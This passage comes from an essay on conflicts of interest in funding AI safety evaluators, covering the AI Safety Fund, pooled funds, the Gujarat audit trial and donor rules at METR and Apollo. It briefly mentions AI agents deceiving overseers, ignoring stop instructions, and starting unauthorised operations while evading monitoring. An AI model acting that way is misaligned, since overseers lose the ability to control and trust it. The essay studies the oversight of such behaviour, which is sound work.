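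Still, the fund did pay for work that could embarrass the companies behind it. One grantee, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of how well an AI model can help someone solve practical problems in a virology laboratory, and a high score is bad news for the model's developer.

### The payers' association takes over

Late in 2024 the fund invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. That December, the University of California, Santa Cruz passed the first two calls on to its researchers and named Meridian Prime as the funder (UCSC, 2024). Meridian was no longer in charge by the time anyone received a grant.

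On 12 May 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was winding down and planned to finish by the end of September. It blamed a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding environment for American nonprofits. The Frontier Model Forum, which dates the announcement to June, then began managing the fund directly. Meridian appears to have stopped managing the fund because it ran out of money, not because anyone pushed it out over a study.

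The change nevertheless put the member firms' own association in charge of the pool. Most of the six company representatives on the Frontier Model Forum's board at the end of 2025 worked in policy or public affairs. Two of the six firms, Amazon and Meta, had joined only in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*, and the Forum lists neither among the fund's supporters. Both therefore help oversee the body that runs the fund, although they apparently gave it nothing, while the philanthropic donors have no seat on the board.

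The two rounds compare as follows.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | April 2024 | December 2025 |
| Administrator at the time | Meridian Institute | Frontier Model Forum |
| Route in | Invitation | Open calls, over 100 proposals |
| Total | $4 million | Over $5.2 million |
| Recipients | 12 | 11 |
| Average grant | About $333,000 | About $473,000 |

It is unclear who chose the second group of grantees. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* credits "a rigorous review process" without naming a reviewer. Experts recruited by Meridian may have ranked the proposals before Meridian closed, or the Forum's staff may have ranked them afterwards. The board may or may not have approved the list. The companies would have had much more say in some of these cases than in others, and publishing the reviewers' names would resolve most of the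 uncertainty.

The answer matters because several recipients test the member firms' own models. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that AI systems deceive the people in charge of them, got a grant to build monitors for such deception. FAR.AI is measuring a gap between safety and attackers' abilities in large language models. Faculty AI is automating attempts to get dangerous biological help from models, and SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. SecureBio and another recipient, Nemesys Insights, probably also received money in the first round, since the Forum says the fund supported an earlier project by each.

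The list doesn't look like a reward for friendliness to member firms, because a good monitor for scheming may well catch one of their products scheming. But an evaluator that has won two grants will probably want a third, and it now has to apply to an association of the companies it evaluates. If it were writing a harsh report on a member's model in the month before the next deadline, it would have a reason to soften the report that it didn't have when Meridian ran the fund.

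The fund may not have many more application deadlines. The Frontier Model Forum's annual report describes it as a $12 million initiative, and the two rounds came to about $9.2 million, so at most about $2.8 million remains, before any running costs. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists no third round and reserves the remaining money for "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent bottlenecks. Whoever defines the bottleneck for a narrow project has largely chosen the researcher, since few groups may be able to do the work.

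Meridian was independent of the AI companies but depended on other clients, and when those clients left, the fund lost its independence. A fund could guard against this kind of takeover fairly cheaply if its founding agreement named a second administrator, barred any association of the payers from taking the job, and set aside enough money to pay the administrator until the last grant ends.

A government can also run the pool. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, or about 21%, and Microsoft is also a partner. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and awarded grants to 60 projects in its first round. OpenAI is thus paying into a pool that no association of AI companies runs. The institute has its own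 interests, since a government may want good relations with AI companies or quick growth in the industry, but it won't close if a consultancy runs short of new business.

### A levy on AI investment

The AI Safety Fund mostly pays for research, such as building a new test. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and Alejandro Tlaie of SaferAI, another AI safety nonprofit, propose a pooled fund for assessments, in which an outsider examines a particular company's model. They argue that many assessors are small, and that depending on fees from the companies they assess gives them a conflict of interest.

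Financial auditing rules often limit the share of an assessor's income that may come from one client, but such limits work badly in a field with so few clients. An assessor that earned equal amounts from six companies would get almost 17% of its income from each. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that limits of 10% or 15% may therefore be hard to meet, and may need to be higher. It also warns that an auditor who meets formal independence rules might still think that future work depends on favourable findings.

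Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put the leading companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion, which gives:

- 0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million
- 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

They compare the resulting contribution, $10 million to $50 million per company, with the average fee a large listed American company pays its financial auditors. Even $10 million is more than the AI Safety Fund awarded in its two rounds combined. The contribution would also grow with the industry, without anyone negotiating a new grant. A company that invested $200 billion would owe $100 million.

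If the company's payment depends only on its investment, it also can't pay a little less after a harsh report, an advantage the proposal doesn't dwell on. But this holds only if the company can't leave, and Koivula and Tlaie don't describe a law that would compel it to stay. Because the levy is based on investment, a developer that rents its computing power may record the rent as an operating cost and owe very little, while a rival that builds its own data centres pays in full. Companies would also have to agree on which buildings and chips count as "general-purpose AI".

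The fund, not the companies, would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and would set minimum qualifications and approved methods. Assessors would rotate off a company after a fixed period. They could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the assessment fund, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and cite Meridian's original role as a precedent for independent management. They published this on 31 July 2025, more than two months after Meridian announced it was closing. The precedent shows that companies will accept an outside administrator, but also that the job can easily pass back to them.

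### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence against letting organizations choose their own inspectors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to file an audit every year. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator.

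The system already had several of the safeguards that people propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Most of the plants made textiles, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

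Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that fell under this part of the audit rules. They placed 233 at random in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. For the treatment group, four things changed over two years:

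1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

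Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could check those auditors' reports. About 56% of the colleges' readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported about 85% as within it, so roughly 29 readings in every 100 were false passes. The new arrangement cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to five or six per 100.

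The auditors also chose their false readings carefully, usually putting them just below the limit to keep the client out of trouble without looking too good to be true. Under the old system, 73% of their readings for airborne particles were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of the plants in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare how the same firm reported under each. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. Because the firms were the same, the difference can't come from the new system attracting more honest auditors. The comparison is much better evidence than surveys or case studies can give that the need to please a payer changes what people report.

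Factories in the treatment group also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most reason to cut back because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few very dirty factories in the control group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, but they thought those readings were genuine and gave the larger figure as their main result.

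Nobody knows how much of this was due to the pool, because the trial changed four things together and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If a pool paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still get more work. Raising auditors' pay without checking their readings would let them keep the extra money and make up the numbers as before.

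Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which hints that the bonus had an effect. But auditors had already reported more pollution at these plants than at the others in the first year, so random assignment, fixed pay and checks seem to have had some effect before the bonus began. The comparison across years is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because something else could have changed at the same time.

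An AI assessment fund that copied only the pooled money would adopt the part of the trial with the least separate evidence behind it. Koivula and Tlaie's plan also has the fund choose the assessors, but much of the rest relies on rotation and qualifications, and Gujarat had both while its auditors were making up readings. The plan would be closer to the trial if a second assessor repeated a random fifth of the tests and the fund assigned later work based on how well the results matched.

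Checking a result by repeating the test is harder with AI than with waste water. Two colleges that sample the same outlet should get nearly the same number, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous because one tried harder to make it misbehave. A fund could still check simpler things, such as whether the assessor ran the tests it described and whether the same prompts give the same failure rate. That would catch made-up results, but not a habit of choosing easy tests.

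The researchers raised the money for the pool and the treatment plants paid nothing into it, so the trial doesn't show whether plants would have kept contributing to a fund that exposed them. The plants also couldn't refuse their auditors without risk, because the regulator could close a plant that filed no audit and cut off its water and electricity. The threat was weaker in practice, since about 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit in the first year. An AI company that contributes voluntarily, by contrast, can leave the pool, and it could refuse access to its model if it disliked its assessor.

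### Bond ratings before and after borrowers paid

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, moved in the opposite direction, from charging investors to charging the borrowers. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's switched in July 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers too, in 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Better bonds can't explain why S&P caught up, because Moody's rated the same bonds and did not change its fees that year.

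The bonds in the study date from 1971 to 1978. In a 2011 summary, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about 20% of one rating category. That lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving a borrower $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The rise was small, but S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

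This was one change at one agency, and it wasn't randomly assigned. S&P could have had other reasons to become more generous in 1974, although it would be odd if those reasons applied only to the bonds with the largest conflicts of interest. The study shows that changing who pays can shift expert judgements modestly in the payer's favour. Pooling is one way to change who pays, but the study didn't test it.

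Having investors pay for ratings again wouldn't make them neutral, either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of the investor who was their client. They leaned less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a bad rating. If donors who expect an AI catastrophe took over funding AI evaluations, we should expect the evaluations to lean towards the donors' views in a similar way, and should want readers to be able to check the results.

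### Interests that all the payers share

The main objection to pools is that they protect evaluators from pressure by a single firm but not from interests that all the firms share. If one of the six companies contributing $2 million each withdraws over a report, the $12 million pool shrinks by a sixth. If the administrator spreads the loss evenly, the evaluator that wrote the report loses only a sixth of its grant, whereas under a direct contract it would have lost the whole fee. But a finding that all six companies dislike could empty the pool, and then every evaluator it supports would lose its funding, including those that had nothing to do with the report.

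So the protection depends on the finding. If an evaluator shows that one company's agent ignores instructions to stop, the other five have little reason to object and may welcome it. If the evaluator shows that the usual way of training agents makes all of them ignore such instructions, all six companies have the same reason to object. The pool gives less protection to this second kind of finding, which matters more for public policy.

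The pool's administrator can also be influenced by what it expects contributors to want, because it needs their next round of contributions as much as a nonprofit needs its next grant. If it chooses uncontroversial subjects to please them, that choice affects every grant the pool makes.

The objection that contributors share an interest is strongest against a pool that they run and refill voluntarily, such as the AI Safety Fund since 2025. It has much less force when contributions are compulsory and the companies can't replace the administrator. Supporters of pools can point to Gujarat, where every factory over the limit wanted a lenient auditor, yet reporting became far more honest. Those factories had no control over the pool and could not shrink it by leaving. By contrast, the three tobacco companies that founded the Center for Indoor Air Research pooled their money, but their executives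 went on picking some of the projects.

Adding funders with different interests should also help, as it did at the Health Effects Institute. The AI Safety Fund's philanthropic donors might have filled this role, although they now have no formal say in how the Forum runs the fund. Their interests may also be closer to the companies' than they appear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that donors such as Tallinn have much of their own wealth invested in AI. Chen gives no figures, and a person who owns AI shares can still want to hear bad news about the technology. But if the suspicion is right, a crash in AI shares could reduce both philanthropic and corporate contributions to a pool at the same time.

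The companies seem to be finding more interests in common. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body for AI safety without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. All three helped to found the AI Safety Fund. Once they have agreed on a standard, each will prefer research showing that products which meet it are safe, and their rivalry will do less to protect an evaluator who finds otherwise.

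Even if everyone who paid into a pool acted in good faith, a well-meaning committee could narrow a field's methods much as the company did in Holman and Bruner's model. Six companies and four donors who choose separately may back ten different methods, including some good ones that a committee would have rejected. If one committee is the only large funder, a method it dislikes may disappear. An administrator could reduce this risk by dividing the money between two or three panels that don't consult each other, or by drawing lots among all the proposals that reach a set standard. A lottery would pass over some excellent projects, but it would also leave the payers with nobody to lobby about the final choice.

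## Rules on who may give and how much

A pooled fund still takes money from AI companies. A nonprofit can instead refuse money from payers whose influence it fears, or limit how much it accepts from them. An exclusion bars a whole class of payers, such as AI companies. A cap lets them give but limits their share of the nonprofit's income. Diversification means collecting from many payers so that none supplies very much, usually without a fixed limit.

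Exclusion rules address what a funder wants, and they apply even to a gift of $100. Caps and diversification reduce how much the nonprofit depends on each funder, whatever that funder wants. A nonprofit that refuses money from every AI company could still have to close if one foundation stopped funding it, and one that caps each AI company's share could still lose all of those companies at once.

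### METR's rule on gifts from employees

METR has never accepted payment from AI companies, but its rule on donations from their employees has become stricter. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, it was open to gifts from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as employees' gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", meaning people who work for the developers of the most capable models.

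The words "at the direction of" cover gifts made through donor-advised funds, which wealthy Americans often use. Such a fund is an account at a charity that legally owns the money but normally follows the donor's recommendations. Without those words, an employee could put shares into a fund, recommend a grant to METR, and truthfully say that the money was no longer hers.

METR's *Why donate?* says that support from a wide range of independent donors keeps METR's evaluations independent and trustworthy and makes its research as accurate as possible, but the page gives no specific reason for barring employees. One plausible reason is that the old rule required METR to decide who counted as a senior decision-maker, which is awkward at a company where a junior researcher may run an important safety test. A flat ban avoids that judgement, but it also excludes an engineer who wants to give $50.

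METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy, which is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the policy's central test. METR writes down the full details of any potential conflicts among the staff working on a risk assessment, then asks whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Suppose an analyst's husband works at Anthropic. An outsider might not mind if she only formats the charts, but most people would mind if she decides whether Anthropic's safeguards are adequate.

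The test is sensible, but it requires METR's staff to guess what an outsider would think. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. The essay is hostile and gives no example of friendship changing a METR finding, but it identifies a source of influence that no rule about donations can remove.

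### Other places to draw the line

Apollo Research also evaluates AI companies' models, but it charges for the work. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market fee and refuses any fee that depends on the result. It also refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and no one with a financial interest in a company may take part in evaluating that company.

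METR accepts gifts, but not from AI companies, while Apollo accepts fees from those companies but not gifts. Apollo seems to reason that a company gets something definite for a fee, whereas a grant on top of it could look like a reward. But Apollo still needs repeat business, and a client can hire someone else next time. METR takes no fees from the companies, so it has none to lose, though it does use their free tokens.

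Apollo's rule also has a gap. As worded, it allows Apollo's grant from the AI Safety Fund, which may have included money from companies whose models Apollo tests. The grant was announced the month after Apollo published its norms.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies and advocates limiting it, has refused all corporate money since 2022. Its rule is broader than METR's in that it covers companies of every kind, not just AI developers, but narrower in that a ban on corporate money doesn't by itself stop a company's employees or shareholders from giving. A strict rule is easier for AI Now to keep than for an evaluator, because AI Now mostly writes about policy and the industry, which requires no expensive testing or company's permission.

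A nonprofit can also take a company's money once and decline a continuing relationship. The Blender Foundation, which maintains free software for 3D graphics, accepted Anthropic as a member of its development fund, and some of its community objected. According to the foundation's *Upcoming Blender Development Fund and AI Policies*, it apologised for not consulting contributors first and turned the membership into a single donation. Blender doesn't evaluate Anthropic, so less depends on its independence. But switching to a single donation would help an evaluator too, because a company that has already paid and isn't expected to pay again has much less to threaten with.

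### Employee wealth after Anthropic's listing

Rules about employees' gifts mattered less when few employees could give much. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). At that day's closing price, its employees' options and other equity were worth over $270 billion, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026). The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September.

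Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million each, and 600 early employees held more than $100 million. The seven founders each had over $20 billion. Much of this wealth is still in unsold shares, but Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day.

A lot of this money may go to charity. In January 2026 the founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that month that staff had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company would match their gifts. If each of the seven founders has at least $20 billion, their pledge alone comes to at least $112 billion (0.8 × 7 × $20 billion). The pledge names no recipients, and most of the money may go to other causes, such as global health, but 1% of it would still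 be about $1.1 billion.

METR's old rule would have worked badly with donors this rich, because it capped what employees could give as a group but didn't prevent dependence on a single employee. METR's *Updates* lists commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Under the rule, employees could have supplied just under half of that, about $35 million, and any one of the 600 early employees could have given the full $35 million.

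### Gifts that depend on a share price

An evaluator that is promised an employee's shares also acquires a financial interest in the success of the company it is testing. Suppose Anthropic employees promise an evaluator 100,000 shares over the next few years. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the shares are worth about $9.7 million. If the evaluator then publishes a damaging report and the share price falls by 5%, the promised gift loses about $490,000 in value, even if no donor is angry about the report.

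A nonprofit that sells donated shares on the day they arrive no longer has a financial interest in the price of those shares, but it still has an interest in the value of future gifts. A large fall in the company's value can end the giving altogether. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety lost about $32 million a year in grants that had depended on the exchange's success, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), from the newsletter Inside the Black Box.

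A pledge to donate shares may also affect the donor's own judgement. If a founder has $20 billion in shares and has pledged 80% of them, a 5% fall in the price loses her $1 billion, of which $800 million would have gone to charity. Her pledge reduces her personal interest in a high share price, but it also gives her another reason to want one, because the causes she cares about would get more money. She may find it easier to act on that reason with a clear conscience than to act for personal gain.

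Some employees with equity reply that it hardly affects their decisions, and that the good they can do with the money is worth the conflict of interest. They may well be right about themselves, since many people joined AI companies because they worried about the technology, and some would gladly fund a harsh critic of their employer. But neither a nonprofit nor its readers can check a donor's motives.

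Barring shareholders might make more sense than barring employees. METR's wording rules out an employee who has sold every share but apparently allows donations from someone who resigned last month with $100 million in shares. METR may prefer its version because employment is easier to check than an investment portfolio.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need, and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. An evaluator that had been promised a large number of Anthropic shares would have trouble meeting that standard, even if it never owned any.

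### Investors behind the foundations

A ban on donations from AI company employees doesn't exclude investors, who may own far more of a company than most of its staff do. In a post, Bak-Coleman, first author on the studies of social media research, describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. People also move between jobs at the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies in place of AI companies, and doubts that a charity in the middle would reassure them.

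In one example, Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at RAND, a large American research organisation, which got money from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof. RAND could equally have picked METR because very few groups do the kind of testing METR does.

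AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that METR staff helped to write, apparently doesn't deal with this either. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations, publishes the standard. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

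Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published a policy that requires staff who investigate grants to list their close relationships and financial interests at least once a year. Its lawyers then decide how to handle each conflict. They may tell the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or take the investigator off the grant. Staff also may not trade in companies on a restricted list.

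These rules govern the foundation's employees, so they don't cover the investments of the people whose money it gives away, and they can do little about people who have left. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation and used to run it, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* described these ties and found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced the foundation's grants.

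SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices, shows how hard such ties are to interpret. According to the newsletter, its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Anthropic has consistently ranked first in SaferAI's scores, which could reflect Tallinn's influence or could mean only that Anthropic was the best of a weak group. SaferAI has also cut Anthropic's score repeatedly, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5.

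An investor three steps away from an evaluator has much less control over it than a client does, because a foundation and sometimes a second grantmaker make their own decisions in between. METR has also published weaknesses it found in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Bak-Coleman would answer that the public has to trust the arrangement as well as the people in it. Good reports help build that trust but aren't enough, because outsiders can't compare them with the reports a more distant evaluator would have written.

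### Reliance on one foundation

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, roughly 30% to 40% of all tracked funding. The figure is only a rough guide, because the newsletter also wrongly gives $336 million as the foundation's total giving to all causes since 2011. But nobody seems to doubt that the foundation is the largest funder in the field. It has called for others to join it in "AI safety and security need more funders".

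Some groups, such as Epoch AI, depend on it much more than average. According to the newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, known for a short public statement that AI could cause human extinction, got nearly half of its operating revenue from it in 2022 and 2023.

Grant income can change suddenly. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Its tax return doesn't explain the drop, but part of it may be due to accounting, because American charities often record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million in assets left, enough for about 27 months at that rate if it could have spent all of them. These savings probably protected its researchers more than any rule about donors could have.

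A dominant funder can also narrow a field without pressuring the groups it supports. The founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety project that closed after Coefficient Giving declined to give it $1 million, wrote that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". The founder isn't impartial, having been turned down, and the foundation may have been right to say no. But if the field had five funders of equal size, the founder could have applied to the other four.

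Each nonprofit could try to fix this by capping what it takes from the foundation, but the field would lose money if they all did. Suppose AI safety groups receive $100 million a year, including $35 million from Coefficient Giving. If every group limits the foundation to a quarter of its income, the foundation can give at most about $21.7 million alongside the other $65 million. Total funding then falls 13%, to $86.7 million, unless someone else gives more. Bringing in more funders, as the foundation has called for, is therefore the better remedy if they come forward.

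### How large a share is safe

A cap on the share of the budget that any one member or donor may supply is meant to give a nonprofit time to replace one who leaves. Suppose a nonprofit spends $4 million a year, takes in the same amount, and has $1 million in reserve. If a member firm that pays 40% of the budget ($1.6 million a year) leaves, the reserve covers the gap for 7.5 months. If the firm pays 10% ($0.4 million a year), the reserve covers the gap for 30 months.

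In general, if the budget is B, the reserve is R and the departing payer's share is s, the reserve lasts 12R / (sB) months. For this nonprofit:

| Share of the payer who leaves | Yearly gap | Months of cover |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.0 million | 6 |
| 40% | $1.6 million | 7.5 |
| 25% | $1.0 million | 12 |
| 10% | $0.4 million | 30 |
| 5% | $0.2 million | 60 |

Finding a new funder for a large sum can easily take a year. A board that wants at least 12 months of cover should set the cap at R / B, which is 25% here. Doubling the reserve would double the safe cap, so a cap copied from another organisation may be far too strict or far too loose.

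The calculation assumes that only one payer leaves and that the nonprofit doesn't cut its spending. If four members that each pay 10% leave because of the same report, the reserve again lasts only 7.5 months. A cap should therefore count payers together when they are likely to leave together. Employees who hold the same company's shares belong in one group, as do a foundation and any intermediary that passes on its grants.

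Capping each payer's share of the budget can be expensive. Suppose the board of the same nonprofit sets the cap at 10%, when the large member has been paying $1.6 million and many small payers supply the other $2.4 million. The member may now give only about $267,000, which is 10% of the new total of $2.67 million. The nonprofit therefore loses a third of its budget to avoid the risk of losing 40% if the member stops paying.

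A cheaper rule would let the nonprofit take all the money but limit how much of it pays for regular work. The nonprofit could spend $267,000 of the large member's contribution each year and save the other $1.33 million. It would still have to shrink at first, but its reserve would grow from $1 million to $2.33 million in a year, and it could then afford to relax the limit. The member could object to its money sitting in a bank, which is a good reason to agree on the plan before accepting the contribution.

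### Donors with convictions instead of products

A nonprofit that refuses money from companies will usually depend more on donors with strong beliefs about AI. A donor who fears deceptive AI might be more excited by a report titled "AI agents deceive their users" than by one titled "AI agents are honest 96% of the time", even if both describe the same result. That donor might also be quicker to fund whoever wrote the first report.

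Research on obesity offers some evidence that good intentions can distort science. In *White hat bias* (2010), Mark Cope and David Allison define the term as bias that distorts information in the service of ends that people may see as righteous. They examined how later papers described two trials that encouraged young people to drink fewer sugary drinks but did not show a clear overall effect on weight. More than two-thirds of the papers that cited the trials exaggerated the evidence that cutting down on such drinks reduces weight or obesity.

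This evidence concerns how researchers cite each other's work, not what donors do. The scientists who exaggerated presumably believed that sugary drinks were harmful, and nobody had to pay them to say so. Cope and Allison had taken money from food and drink companies, among many other funders, and their conclusion suited makers of sugary drinks. But other researchers can check their count, and it is not surprising that scientists would be biased towards a good cause.

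METR's record gives some reason for optimism about independence. One of its best-known studies found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. METR lists this study among its reasons to donate, even though the result is awkward for anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development soon. Its report on the risk of AI agents escaping control was mixed. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small operation without permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. A group that only wanted to please worried donors could have left out the finding about large operations.

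Critics still see the donors' beliefs as a problem. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Many people in the movement think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Some of its donors also own stakes in AI companies, so critics can accuse the same evaluator of exaggerating the danger and of protecting the companies.

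Capping each donor's share and looking for donors who disagree with one another would help more than refusing donors because of their beliefs, since almost everyone who gives money to AI safety does so out of concern about AI. A foundation that thinks the fear of catastrophe is overblown could help a nonprofit considerably by paying for 10% of its work. A nonprofit can also ask donors to commit money for several years before any results exist, so that it doesn't immediately lose a grant over an unexciting finding.

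### The case against refusing money

Turning away members or donors makes a nonprofit smaller, and small nonprofits have trouble competing for staff. METR said in its 2025 appeal that hiring was its main constraint, because it was competing with AI companies for researchers whose pay was rising fast. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, turning down $5 million a year means having ten fewer researchers. An evaluator without enough experts may miss a danger that a slightly compromised but better-staffed one would have found.

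So far METR has coped well. In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. METR then raised $71 million in commitments, almost five times that amount, though these may cover several years. It also hired a senior economist who had worked at OpenAI, and later thanked donors for helping it recruit researchers from leading PhD programmes. But METR is probably the best-known evaluator in the field, and a new group with the same rule might raise very little.

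Excluding some donors can also make a nonprofit more dependent on those who remain. Suppose a nonprofit gets $1 million from AI companies, $1.5 million from one foundation and $1.5 million from small donors. If it refuses the companies' money, its budget falls from $4 million to $3 million, and the foundation's share rises from 37.5% to 50%. This removes pressure from the companies but gives the foundation more influence, so excluding donors without a plan to find new ones can leave researchers less free than before.

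This argument is strongest for groups that don't judge particular companies. A nonprofit that trains students in AI safety has little reason to refuse $20,000 from an Anthropic engineer. A group that publishes verdicts on a company's products has a much stronger reason to refuse such a donation, because readers have to rely on its judgement, and a small doubt about its motives can lead them to distrust an expensive report.

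An employee whose donation METR refuses can give the money to an evaluator with weaker rules, which may then grow faster than METR. A pooled fund would be a better destination. METR lists pooled funds among its supporters, and its current wording seems to allow a fund to pass an employee's money on to METR if the employee didn't choose the recipients, because the employee has not directed a gift to anyone.

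## Control of methods and publication, and dependence on access

Even if METR takes no money from AI companies or their employees, it needs access that only those companies can give. To judge whether a company could lose control of its agents, METR has to run the company's unreleased models, learn how its staff use them, and get honest answers to questions. This is access dependence, or reliance on a company's permission to test its models or see its internal information. A company that pays an evaluator nothing can still respond to a harsh report by declining to take part in the next one.

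How much permission an evaluator needs depends on the study. Anyone with an account can test a released model, though the company may object to some of the tests. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer fully protected outsiders who tested its models in good faith, and that company policies often discouraged such testing. It proposed a "safe harbor" for this work. Evaluators need the company's consent to test an unreleased model or study its internal computations. Only the company knows how often its staff read the alerts from the system that monitors its agents.

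Companies also pick their evaluators. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. Choosing the assessors can produce a selection effect even when the companies don't pay them.

### Contract terms that protect a finding

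A contract for one study can limit the company's control over that study, but it can't guarantee access to the next model. The best-known set of terms is AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves and that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, says in *Governance* that it founded and chairs the Forum. The biosecurity evaluator SecureBio helped to develop AEF-1 and has published an account of how SecureBio meets each part.

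SecureBio never accepts payment that depends on its results. This rule prevents a company from offering, for example, $200,000 for a test and another $100,000 if the model passes. But, like Apollo's similar rule, it doesn't remove the incentive to please a company in the hope of being hired again. SecureBio reduces that incentive by charging companies only its costs for some assessments and taking no money for others, so it has little profit to lose.

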